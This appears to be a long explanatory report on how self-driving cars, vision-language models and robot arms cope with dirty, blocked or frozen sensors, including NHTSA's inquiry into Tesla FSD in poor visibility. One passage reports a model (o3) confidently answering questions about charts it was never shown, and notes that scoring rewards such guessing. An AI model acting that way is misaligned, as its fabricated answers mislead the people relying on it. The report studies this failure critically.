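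The severity of a fault is also hard to judge. The team measured how much each fault changed the images with a standard similarity score, where identical images score 1. The heaviest dirt lowered the score by 0.88. The haze lowered it by only 0.074, which the team calls subtle, but haze of this kind reduced the mAP of the camera-only version of BEVFusion by two fifths. Blur removes the fine detail that a detector needs for small and distant objects but leaves most of the picture looking much the same.

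Real rain in nuScenes affects BEVFusion very differently from the simulated faults. The model scores 69.9 on the rainy scenes and 68.5 overall, so ordinary rain does it no measurable harm. Its night score of 42.8 is misleadingly low because the average covers ten categories, and three of them (buses, trailers and construction vehicles) don't appear in the night scenes. If those three count as zero, the average for the other seven is about 61. The simulated faults therefore represent much worse conditions than most of the real recordings, which is why the team needed to simulate them.

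### The same sensors in a different network

Some fused systems are more sensitive to dirty cameras than BEVFusion is. In January 2025, Kumar, Truong and colleagues applied the WoodScape haze to Simple-BEV, a network that marks the parts of the overhead map that vehicles occupy (*Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion*). The score is the overlap between the marked and true areas, as a percentage of the total area they cover.

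| Sensors | Clear cameras | Hazy cameras | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 47.4 | 34.3 | 13.1 | 28% |
| Cameras and radar | 55.7 | 43.1 | 12.6 | 23% |
| Cameras and lidar | 60.8 | 50.3 | 10.5 | 17% |
| All three | 64.5 | 54.5 | 10.0 | 16% |

The researchers emphasise that the relative loss shrinks as they add sensors. Much of that is because the starting score rises. Adding both radar and lidar reduced the loss in points only from 13.1 to 10.0. The extra sensors raised the score in both conditions but did little to cancel the effect of the haze.

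With cameras and lidar, Simple-BEV's score fell 17%, while BEVFusion's fell 4%. The tasks and scoring measures differ, and the haze may have been heavier in the Simple-BEV test. Simple-BEV also records only whether each small block of space contains a lidar point, so it may rely more on the cameras for a vehicle's shape. How engineers design and train the network therefore partly determines how much a car depends on each sensor.

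### Training with sensors removed

A network can learn to work without a sensor if its training includes examples where that sensor's data is missing. The usual method is to remove all the camera data or all the lidar data from a random share of the examples. The network must then detect the same objects from the remaining data.

*Cross Modal Transformer* (2023) gives a direct comparison using a network called CMT. Its developers trained one version in the ordinary way and another with only lidar in a quarter of the examples and only cameras in another quarter. They also trained versions that used only one kind of sensor.

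| Training | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.1 | 48.7 | 0.0 |
| With random removal | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| Separate single-sensor versions | – | 62.4 | 40.6 |

When sensor inputs were randomly removed during training, one network did almost as well with either sensor alone as a version trained only for that sensor. Its score with both sensors working also rose slightly.

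Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2023) found in *UniBEV* that it matters how often each sensor is removed during training. They removed one sensor in half of the training examples and varied the split between cameras and lidar. When they removed only the cameras, the network scored 3.0 with cameras alone at test time. Training with cameras alone in an eighth of the examples raised that score to 33.2. With lidar alone, the network scored 45.5 even when it had never trained that way, because lidar is the more informative sensor and the network learns to use it well in any case.

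A bad choice of proportions also lowers the score when both sensors work. It was 64.2 when the researchers removed each sensor equally often, but 60.8 when they removed only the cameras. Even with equal removal, the network scored 35.0 with cameras alone, slightly below the 36.9 of a camera-only version. The study has no comparison without any removal, so it can't show whether the method itself lowered the score with both sensors. *MambaFusion* removed sensors with a probability of 15% in training and still scored 74.9 mAP with all of them, more than any rival network in its comparison, so any loss from moderate removal is probably small.

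How the network represents a missing sensor seems to matter less. BEVFusion joins features end to end, so it needs a placeholder when a sensor is missing, usually zeros, which makes the input look very different from normal. Wang and colleagues instead averaged the features from whichever sensors were available, but this raised the average score over all three sensor combinations only from 51.9 to 52.3.

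### Missing, unreliable or both gone

Training of this kind prepares a network for a sensor that is completely missing, but in bad weather the sensor still sends data, only worse. MoME, a network built by Park and colleagues, can process each possible object using camera features, lidar features or both, and a small component called a router chooses among them. The researchers trained the router by removing whole sensors. When lidar was missing, the router sent 92% of the objects to the camera branch, and MoME scored 42.5. In simulated fog, the router did not respond to the weather and sent 99% to the branch that uses both, much as in clear conditions. MoME still did well in fog, with a score of 67.9.

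Wu and colleagues tested whether removing sensor data during training helps a detector handle real changes in conditions. They trained it on clear daytime scenes from Singapore and tested it in rain, at night and in Boston. Removing whole sensors raised the score by only 0.1 points in each case compared with ordinary image masking. They also tried hiding patches of the image and deleting the lidar points everywhere except in those patches, so that only one sensor covered each part of the scene. This method, with the amount of masking increased gradually during training, raised the score by 1.4 to 1.9 points. It may work better because real faults often affect part of the view.

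Sensors can also drop out together. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) removed camera and lidar frames independently. If each is missing 30% of the time, both are missing 9% of the time. BEVFusion's score fell from 68.7 to 43.3 under this test. CMT, which was trained to handle the loss of either sensor, did no better, falling from 70.1 to 42.9. This is surprising because CMT does far better than BEVFusion when only lidar is permanently missing, and the published results don't explain it.

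ModalPatch is an add-on that fills such gaps using stored features from the last six frames. It predicts the missing features and gives less weight to predictions it estimates to be unreliable. With the add-on, CMT scored 58.8 instead of 42.9. This works because most of a road scene changes little in half a second, but ModalPatch can't reveal somebody who first steps into view during the dropout.

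### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla dropped radar from its camera-based driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, in 2021 and also switched it off in older cars that had it. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, chief executive Elon Musk said vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares useful information with random error. He also argued that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution. A related argument is that conflicting sensors add ambiguity. If radar indicates an obstacle where the camera shows open road, the software has to choose which reading to use, and a wrong choice means either a crash or needless braking.

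An extra sensor can make a real system less accurate, although an ideal system would never do worse because it could always ignore the sensor. Suppose a camera locates a car with a typical error of 1 metre, and a radar with a typical, unrelated error of 3 metres. If the software weights each reading correctly, with 90% for the camera, the combined error is 0.95 metres. If it takes a plain average, the error is 1.58 metres, which is worse than using the camera alone. The correct weights also change with the weather. Musk's claim is therefore plausible for a particular radar and version of the software, but it isn't true of radar in general.

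Research gives Musk's claim some support. BEVFusion with its cameras removed did worse than a network that never had cameras, which shows that fusion can make a network too dependent on one kind of sensor. But in Simple-BEV's tests, radar raised the score by 8.3 points with clear cameras and 8.8 with hazy ones. Tesla's vision software may be good enough that radar would add much less, but Musk's post gives no measurements. Fusion can also work better when the more reliable sensors get more weight. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, did this by training a separate model for each sensor to predict when it would fail, which improved a fused object detector by 4.6%.

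People drive by sight, so it is possible to do so at least at the human level of safety. But today's cameras and software may not be as good as human eyes and brains, and matching people may not be enough. People crash in fog and glare, though careful drivers slow down when the view is poor. A camera-only car could slow down too, provided it detects that its view is poor.

### The case for more sensors

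The case for adding other kinds of sensor is that they fail for different reasons. Jalopnik argues that fog, dust and sun glare can leave Tesla's cameras almost blind but have little effect on radar or lidar. This is broadly true of radar. Glare hardly affects lidar either, but thick fog does, so radar is the more useful addition to cameras in fog.

Park and colleagues compared networks in simulated weather. The best camera-only network scored 32.8 in fog, 5.7 in snow and 41.7 in sun glare. The best lidar-only network scored 43.8, 55.9 and 54.2 in the same conditions. MoME, which uses both sensors, scored 67.9, 63.5 and 65.2. Every fused network in the comparison scored at least 52 in all three conditions, but one scored lower in snow than the best lidar-only network, so a second sensor does not always help.

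These results favour more than one kind of sensor, but they are weak evidence about Tesla. The camera-only networks are several years old and were trained on far less data than Tesla has. The scores also depend heavily on exact distances, and a car can often brake correctly for an obstacle without knowing whether it is 38 or 40 metres away. A better test would measure how early each system detects an obstacle it has to brake for.

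The dispute is also about cost. Every extra sensor is another part to buy, calibrate and keep clean. A company that can fit cameras to millions of cars also collects more driving data, which may improve its software. This could favour cameras even if adding lidar would make each car safer.

### What would separate the sensors from the software?

More sensors would not have fixed the software faults in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes. Both cars carried lidar, radar and cameras, but their software failed to use evidence that the sensors had supplied.

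Training data can matter as much as the sensors. With identical sensors, Wu and colleagues' network scored 44.7 in rain when they trained it on 226 clear daytime scenes from Singapore, and 72.9 when they trained it on the full nuScenes training set. The full set has about three times as many scenes and also covers Boston, so training on rain doesn't account for the whole difference. Someone comparing the two systems without knowing how they were trained could easily have blamed the sensors.

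Crash counts have the same weakness. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and cameras and have few injury crashes per mile, as the previous section described. But they also differ from Tesla's in their software, maps and choice of roads, and they drive without anyone at the wheel. A Tesla driver is supposed to step in when needed, which prevents some crashes that the system would have had alone. Passengers may be able to use the two companies' crash counts to choose a car, but engineers can't use them to determine whether adding radar would help.

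Crashes that depend on the choice of sensor may also be too rare to noticeably change the total. Suppose a fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's current rate, and drives 2% of its miles in fog or strong glare. Over 100 million miles, it would have about 67 crashes, with one or two in fog or glare if the risk were the same in all conditions. If leaving out radar tripled the risk in fog and glare, the total would rise to about 70, but chance alone can easily move it by 8 in either direction.

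A controlled comparison would tell us much more. A company could record drives with every sensor, train a version of its software separately for each combination of sensors, and test all the versions on the same scenes, including many with fog, glare or darkness. Separate training matters because switching off a sensor in a finished network mostly measures how much that network relied on it. Testing the versions in simulation would then show whether earlier detection leads to earlier braking, and how often a false radar echo makes the car brake unnecessarily. Tesla's older cars offered a rare chance to test this on the road, since the company could have run the same software version with radar on in some cars and off in others.

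Crash recordings can also help show whether the sensors or the software failed. If a person can easily find the pedestrian in the camera images from before a crash, the cameras captured enough and the software is at fault. If the images show only white glare, better software could have slowed the car but could not have found the pedestrian. Federal investigators are now examining Tesla crashes in poor visibility, and this distinction affects the remedy, because a software update can't add radar to cars built without it.

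## Can a system tell when its sensors are not giving it enough?

Federal investigators examining Tesla crashes in poor visibility want to know how well the cameras work in fog and glare, whether the software recognised that its view had become too poor to rely on, and whether it warned the driver in time. Software that judges whether the view is too poor to rely on is called degradation detection.

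Recognizing inadequate sensor data is a separate problem from seeing well because a neural network returns an answer for any input. If glare turns the image white, an object detector returns a list of objects rather than an error. The list is probably empty, which is also the result for a clear view of an empty road.

A car with weak sensors can still be fairly safe if its software accounts for their limits. If its cameras never detect anything beyond 40 metres, it can drive slowly all the time. A car that normally detects vehicles at 200 metres is in more danger when fog cuts that to 40 and the software doesn't detect the change, because it keeps driving at a speed suited to 200.

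The warning also has to come early. Suppose fog prevents a car from detecting a stopped lorry until it is 60 metres away. At 60 mph, a supervising driver who needs 3 seconds to take over will travel 80 metres before braking and another 51 metres while slowing at 7 m/s². A warning that depends on detecting the lorry therefore comes about 70 metres too late. The software has to react to the fog itself, before there is any obstacle. With the same driver, the car would have to be travelling at about 33 mph or less to stop within 60 metres.

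### Detectors for dirt and glare

The most direct way to detect poor camera images is to use a classifier trained on images that people have labelled as clean, dirty, foggy or full of glare. Simpler checks measure how many pixels have reached maximum brightness, or how much fine detail the image contains. These checks work well for a lens covered in mud but are less reliable in snow, because a smooth white field has little detail even through a clean lens.

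A check based on how different the picture looks would probably have missed the subtle haze that badly degraded the camera-only detector's performance in Kumar and colleagues' tests. It makes more sense to train the check to predict how many objects the detector will miss, but that requires examples of the relevant conditions with the true objects labelled.

Tesla has had trouble with blocked cameras in Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners call their car across a car park with a phone. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) lists the response to camera blockage as part of the problem under investigation. In two cases, cars with snow on their cameras hit parked vehicles. According to Electrek, the software had failed to detect the blockage, and in January 2025 Tesla released updates to detect more blockages from snow and condensation. The users could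 have noticed the blocked view in the phone app, but they didn't stop the cars.

### Cross-checks

A system can also compare sources that ought to agree. If radar detects a large object ahead and the camera detects nothing, one of them is probably wrong, although the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The check fails when both sensors miss the same object, as a camera and a lidar may in thick fog. It also doesn't work in areas that only one sensor covers.

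A car with only cameras can make fewer comparisons. It can compare cameras whose views overlap, but low sun may dazzle all the cameras that face it. It can also detect a frozen picture by checking whether the image changes as it should while the car moves. If an up-to-date map shows a traffic light at the next junction and the camera doesn't detect it, that is also a warning.

The recent past offers another check. A lorry 40 metres ahead on an open road can't vanish in a second, so if its detections stop, the view may have failed. Suppose the view becomes badly degraded in one second out of 1,000, and the detector then loses the lorry for the whole second half the time. In a clear view it does so once in 10,000 seconds. When the lorry disappears from the readings, the chance that the view has degraded is

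(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.83

A tracker that deletes the lorry loses this evidence. But the method can't help with a lorry the car never detected.

### Uncertainty estimates

A detector's confidence scores can fail to warn of missing sensor data, because each score belongs to a detected object. If glare hides a lorry so completely that the network never proposes it as a candidate, the lorry gets no score. Networks can also be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training.

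One remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Suppose five of them estimate the chance that a grey patch is a vehicle. If all five output 0.5, the image is probably ambiguous. If they output 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that the training data didn't determine how to classify such an image. A planner might be cautious in both cases, but an engineer would want to collect more training images only in the second.

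But networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. All five may return an empty list for a washed-out road, and their agreement would look like certainty. Running five networks also takes about five times the computing power.

### Unknown is not the same as free

A map can record where the sensors have actually looked. An occupancy grid divides the ground into cells and stores for each one the probability p that something occupies it. By convention, a cell with no evidence starts at 0.5. Each new reading multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by

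L = Pr(reading if occupied) / Pr(reading if free)

When a laser pulse crosses a map cell and returns from something farther away, the cell is probably empty. Suppose a pulse is a fifth as likely to get through an occupied cell as through a free one, so the likelihood ratio L is 0.2. If errors are independent, three such pulses lower p, the probability that the cell is occupied, from 50% to 17%, then 4%, then 0.8%. No pulse reaches the pavement behind a van, so L is 1 and p stays at 50% there. The system can therefore distinguish the hidden pavement from the empty road.

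The method still makes mistakes when the sensor's behaviour doesn't fit the model. For example, it marks a closed glass door as free. A pulse that never returns is also hard to interpret, because there may have been nothing in range, or fog may have scattered it. If the software marks the whole line as free, it treats fog as open road. If it marks the line as unknown, it may also mark much of a clear road ahead as unknown, since distant asphalt reflects little light back to the car.

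A grid cell can have an occupancy probability of 0.5 because the sensors never covered it, or because one reading indicated an obstacle and another indicated free space. Some grids distinguish these cases by storing the amount of evidence separately from the probability. They also need to let old evidence expire, because a cell that was free two seconds ago may now be occupied.

The basic difficulty remains for a camera-only car, because a network has to infer from the image which ground is free. If glare makes the network miss an obstacle, the map will mark occupied road as free.

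### What a false alarm costs

Making any of these methods more sensitive would also raise more false alarms. Suppose the view is dangerously poor for one minute in 1,000. If a detector catches 95% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others, only about 9% of its warnings will be correct. Drivers who get ten false warnings for every real one will probably learn to ignore them. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make about 49% of warnings correct if the detector still caught 95% of the dangerous minutes, but with the same software this usually requires a stricter threshold, which misses more of them.

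A false alarm can endanger the traffic behind if the car also brakes. The best-documented case concerns obstacles that weren't there, rather than false warnings of poor visibility. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years, after some owners complained of "phantom braking". Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the road surface. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints directly. After it added reports from Tesla and other sources and removed duplicates, the reports covered about 25,900 vehicles, or nearly 4% of the 695,000.

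NHTSA identified no crashes and closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act, though it noted that it had not ruled out a defect. Tesla had released updates in early 2022 that targeted the false braking, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Some of the data matched the timing of Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. False braking was a nuisance for many drivers and, at least in this record, rarely dangerous, but it still gives a manufacturer a strong reason to make its software less sensitive.

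### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. NHTSA opened the investigation *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and examined whether the system responded appropriately to reduced visibility.

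By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and narrowed its investigation. Its closing summary for that phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes the alleged defect as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Tesla created its degradation detection system in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

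Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where FSD again failed to detect the problem or warned too late. In each crash, it had lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or had never detected it. As in the lorry example, the system could have treated the sudden loss of a tracked vehicle as a warning, but if it had never detected the vehicle, it could have relied only on the quality of the image.

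NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis that same day. It put the number of vehicles at 3,203,754 and said it would examine six more incidents. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis involves deeper technical work and usually takes up to 18 months, which would run until September 2027. The analysis can lead to a recall, or NHTSA can close it without one.

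### Tesla's update and its replies

Tesla began work on an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla's own analysis was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. Tesla did not expect a difference in the other six. NHTSA's concerns extend to the updated system. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or to which cars.

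Much of Tesla's side isn't public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that publishing its first response, which included its internal analysis of how effective FSD is, would give competitors an unfair advantage and that others might use the material to smear its brand. Tesla later requested confidentiality for an entire follow-up response, so NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists.

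Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If this means giving the network the camera's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, it could recover detail that the processing had lost. It couldn't recover detail from pixels that had reached their maximum, and it would do much less against fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind the claim.

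### What nine crashes can establish

Nine crashes don't show how often the system fails to notice a poor view. When it warns in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash, so the successes don't appear in the sample. Even if a system caught 99% of poor views, nearly all the crashes in such a sample would involve the ones it missed. Human drivers also crash in glare and fog, and without the miles driven, the count can't be used to compare their crash rate with the system's.

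The figure could also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

The crashes are better evidence about what can go wrong. They happened in common driving conditions, and in some of them the car drove on without a timely warning while it had no record of a vehicle directly ahead. NHTSA also thinks the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they needed to step in. This matters because the system relies on the driver as its backup.

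### The questions of July 2026

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests. Several of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), would supply what the crash sample lacks:

- how many miles Tesla's cars have driven in each mode, month by month;
- how often two versions of the visibility check were right and wrong, with their thresholds;
- how long the system takes to recognise a poor view, alert the driver and disengage;
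- which kinds of reduced visibility it cannot recognise at all.

NHTSA also asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. The phantom-braking case involved the same trade-off. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency wants any studies of how that affected drivers. A less noticeable alert annoys people less when it is false, but a driver who is looking elsewhere can easily miss it.

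The request that drew the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had already given to NHTSA. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches what cameras miss. That is a guess from the document's title, though it has some support because NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The contents are not public, and the document may concern one narrow situation or an early version of the software.

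Tesla had until 12 August to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the ones about the radar document, the list of crashes and the changes to false braking. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. As of early December 2026, NHTSA had not found a defect in this case, and Tesla had not issued a recall over it.

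### Models that describe pictures they don't have

Models that answer questions about images allow a more direct test, because their output can state that the image is missing. A tester can remove the image, ask the question anyway, and count how often the model answers as though the image were there.

OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and reported the results in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025). Its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, but the comparison shows that such models don't inevitably give confident answers when their input is missing. During training, OpenAI had given GPT-5 impossible tasks and rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't complete them.

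A missing image is the easiest case to detect, because ordinary software can check whether a file is attached. A photograph taken with a thumb over half the lens is harder, because the model has to work out whether the answer lies in the covered half. The models tested in *Beyond the Visible* were weak at noticing this kind of occlusion.

Ordinary scoring encourages guessing. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while honestly answering "I can't see the image" earns nothing. If each wrong answer lost a third of a point, guessing would earn 0.25 − 0.75/3 = 0, the same as abstaining. Models can often do better than a blind guess. *HumanSightBench* (2026) notes that some items in visual tests can be partly solved from the wording or from general knowledge. A model could therefore score well on such items while making little use of the picture,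 and no one could tell this from the score.

### How reliable is their sight when the image is there?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

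Some model had already got each of these questions wrong, so they are harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. Even so, the lower figure is more relevant to a machine that has to judge its view repeatedly during a trip. The limited benefit of reasoning also makes sense, because a model that has misread the picture will mostly draw more conclusions from the same misreading if it thinks for longer.

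*HumanSightBench*, which has 2,876 questions in seven categories ranging from reading text to following objects, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy. It describes this kind of sight as a prerequisite for reliable visual assistance, so a high score would not be enough to show that a model is reliable. Neither benchmark measures whether a model recognises that an image is too poor to answer from.

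Testers could measure this by asking each question twice, once with a clear image and once with the crucial part covered or washed out. A model that always answers would fail on the covered images, and one that refuses whenever a picture looks slightly unusual would fail on the clear ones. OpenAI's test with the charts removed counts only unjustified answers, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

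## What does a robot do when its camera is blocked, dark or frozen?

A network that moves a robot arm has to output the next movements several times a second, whatever the cameras deliver, so it usually can't reply that the picture is missing, as a model that answers questions can.

Many newer robot arms run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Roboticists call this kind of controller a policy. The instruction sets the goal, such as putting the black bowl on the plate. A scene camera shows the arm, the objects and the destination from a distance. A wrist camera moves with the gripper and shows the last few centimetres before a grasp. Some models also receive proprioception, which means sensor readings from the joints and gripper.

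The model outputs a short run of movements called a chunk. Each movement typically has seven numbers: three to shift the hand, three to turn it and one to open or close the fingers. The robot carries out the first few movements, then the model computes a new chunk from fresh readings. In the first experiments below, this happens every 0.25 or 0.4 seconds, so a bad picture affects the arm almost at once.

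### What each input contributes

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T from NVIDIA, in LIBERO, a popular simulation of household tasks on a tabletop. The researchers removed either the objects or the robot from one camera's image. Everything remained in the simulation, and the other camera still showed it. The table gives the share of tasks completed before and after the removal, with 150 episodes per figure.

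| Left out of the picture | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, scene camera | 94.7% → 42.0% | 96.7% → 82.7% |
| Objects, wrist camera | 95.3% → 2.7% | 98.7% → 0% |
| Robot, scene camera | 95.3% → 50.7% | 97.3% → 46.7% |
| Robot, wrist camera | 96.0% → 49.3% | 96.7% → 73.3% |

Hiding the objects from the scene camera lowered π0.5's success rate by about 53 percentage points and GR00T's by only 14. Hiding them from the wrist camera lowered both models' success rates to almost zero, although the scene camera still showed every object. An error of a centimetre can ruin a grasp, and the distant scene camera probably shows too little detail to correct it.

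Proprioception gives a robot the position of its hand from joint readings, but not the positions of the objects around it. It therefore partly makes up for a missing view of the robot but not for a missing view of the objects. When the arm and palm were hidden from the scene camera, π0.5 completed 63.3% of tasks, compared with 18.7% for a version trained without proprioception. When the objects were hidden from the wrist camera, both versions completed 2.7%.

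The importance of each camera also changes during a task. Suh and colleagues replaced one camera's image with one from ten frames earlier and checked which camera's image the next movement fitted better. π0.5's movements fitted the scene camera's image better in 57% to 62% of cases while the arm was carrying an object, compared with 18% to 42% in the other phases.

In much of LIBERO, a model can infer the task from the arrangement of objects, without the instruction. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) cut the connections inside π0.5 through which the instruction could influence the image features or the movements. In the Spatial set, where each task has its own arrangement of objects, the model still completed 70.5% of tasks, down from 98.5%. In the Goal set, where ten tasks share one arrangement, it completed 10.5%, about what it would get by picking one of the ten at random.

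### A black picture and a frozen one

A hand over the lens or a power cut can turn a camera's image black. A communication failure may instead freeze the image on the last good frame. Suh and colleagues simulated both faults from the start of the task, in one camera at a time, and ran 450 episodes per condition.

| Fault | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% |
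| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6% | 0% |

A frozen picture also leads to more violent failures than a black one. On the Spatial tasks, π0.5 pushed some other object more than 2 cm out of place in 42.7% of episodes when the wrist picture was frozen, compared with 5.3% when it was black. Contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for about a quarter of a second in 36% of the frozen episodes and in none of the black ones.

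A black picture can change the robot's movements immediately, but a frozen one still looks normal, so its effect can be delayed. For the first second after the wrist camera's picture froze, the arm moved in almost exactly the same direction as it did with a working camera. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the freeze, the two directions had almost nothing in common. The frozen picture still showed the hand short of the bowl, so the model may have kept commanding the arm to approach the bowl after it had already done so.

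The effect of a fault also depends on when it starts. π0.5 completed none of the Spatial tasks when the wrist picture was frozen from the start, but it completed 69.3% when the picture froze after the gripper had closed. When the scene picture froze at that later stage, it completed only 6.7%. This makes sense because a held bowl looks much the same in the wrist picture all the way to the plate, while the scene picture shows how far the arm has come. When the wrist picture went black after the grasp, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of episodes without proprioception and 4.0% with it.

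A black picture harms performance partly because it is unusual, not only because information is missing. Suh and colleagues replaced the network's features for the black scene picture with average features from normal training pictures. This added no information about the current scene, yet π0.5's success rate on the Spatial tasks rose from 22.7% to 64.7%. The robot also disturbed other objects twice as often, perhaps because it moved more. The same replacement made almost no difference when the wrist picture was black from the start, with successes going from 35 to 36 out of 150.

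### Losing a camera halfway through

In *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a robot can still perform a task when a camera stops working partway through. Their test, MAIL-Bench, has 18 tasks in simulated kitchens, with 50 scenes each. A policy first attempts all 900 scenes with working cameras. It then repeats the ones it completed, but a camera cuts out after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the first attempt took. The software marks the view as missing instead of sending a black picture.

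With all cameras working, π0.5 completed 362 scenes and GR00T N1.5 completed 405. The table gives the share of this ability that each retained.

| Cameras lost | Point of loss | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 30% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Wrist | 60% | 30.7% | 37.7% |
| Both third-person | 30% | 34.0% | 24.7% |
| Both third-person | 60% | 47.6% | 40.7% |
| All | 30% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| All | 60% | 17.6% | 12.4% |

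The figures are averages over the 18 tasks, with any task the model never completed counted as zero. π0.5 never completed three of the tasks, so its average retention on the other 15 was about a fifth higher than the table shows.

The effect of losing a camera also varied widely between tasks. π0.5 could turn on the tap in 30 scenes. It still succeeded in all of them when it lost both third-person cameras at the 30% point, but failed in all of them when it lost the wrist camera. The third-person cameras mattered more for closing the fridge. π0.5 retained 70% of its successes without the wrist camera and 9% without the third-person ones, perhaps because a fridge door is too large for a close-up to show where it is.

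Short gaps can be just as harmful. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) gave a real two-armed robot six tasks, including closing a zipper and folding a towel, with five attempts at each. An ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts when it received all its images. It succeeded in 2 of 30 when, each time it computed a chunk of actions, there was a 10% chance that it received no images from any of its three cameras.

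With a 10% loss, an attempt that takes 20 chunks has only about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of avoiding every gap. When the robot switched to a chunk computed without images, the commanded position jumped about three times as far as usual, which may have been enough to spoil a grasp.

### Does it matter if the target is hidden?

Results from two extensions of LIBERO seem to conflict on this question. *LIBERO-Occ* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed an extra object between the scene camera and the target (the object to be grasped), the destination or both. π0.5's success rate fell from 90.0% on the original tasks to 40.6%, and the rates of four other existing models fell by 31 to 52 percentage points. π0.5 completed 67.9% of tasks when the obstacle hid the destination, 29.8% when it hid the target, and 9.7% when obstacles hid both. Several models failed almost completely on the Goal tasks when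 most of the target was out of view.

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports almost the opposite. π0.5 still completed 93.4% of tasks when the target object was masked in the images, compared with 97.2% normally. Masking the gripper and the areas where it touches things lowered the figure to 47.5%.

Much of the conflict probably comes from the number of cameras. The main results in *LIBERO-Occ* use the scene camera alone, while the models in *LIBERO-VPro* normally also had a wrist camera. Adding a wrist camera added only 2 to 8 points on the original tasks, but 22 to 46 points when an obstacle blocked the scene camera.

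The amount hidden differs too. The *LIBERO-VPro* average includes masks that cover only a quarter of the target and masks that appear for only part of the task. In three quarters of the tasks in the *LIBERO-Occ* Object set, the obstacle hides more than 57% of the target from the scene camera. A mask over a bowl may also still show the robot where the bowl is. Shi and colleagues found that success with a masked target depended heavily on whether they filled the masked area with background, black or a mosaic.

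A physical obstacle also makes the scene unfamiliar. Li and colleagues checked that the original demonstration still worked in every scene with an obstacle, so a robot that replayed it would have passed. The models' failures therefore show that their movements depend on the picture, but some failures may come from the strange object rather than from what it hides. *LIBERO-VPro* partly tests this. Adding an object that resembled the target in category, colour, shape or use lowered π0.5's score by only 3 to 9 points, so unfamiliarity alone probably doesn't explain a loss of 50 points.

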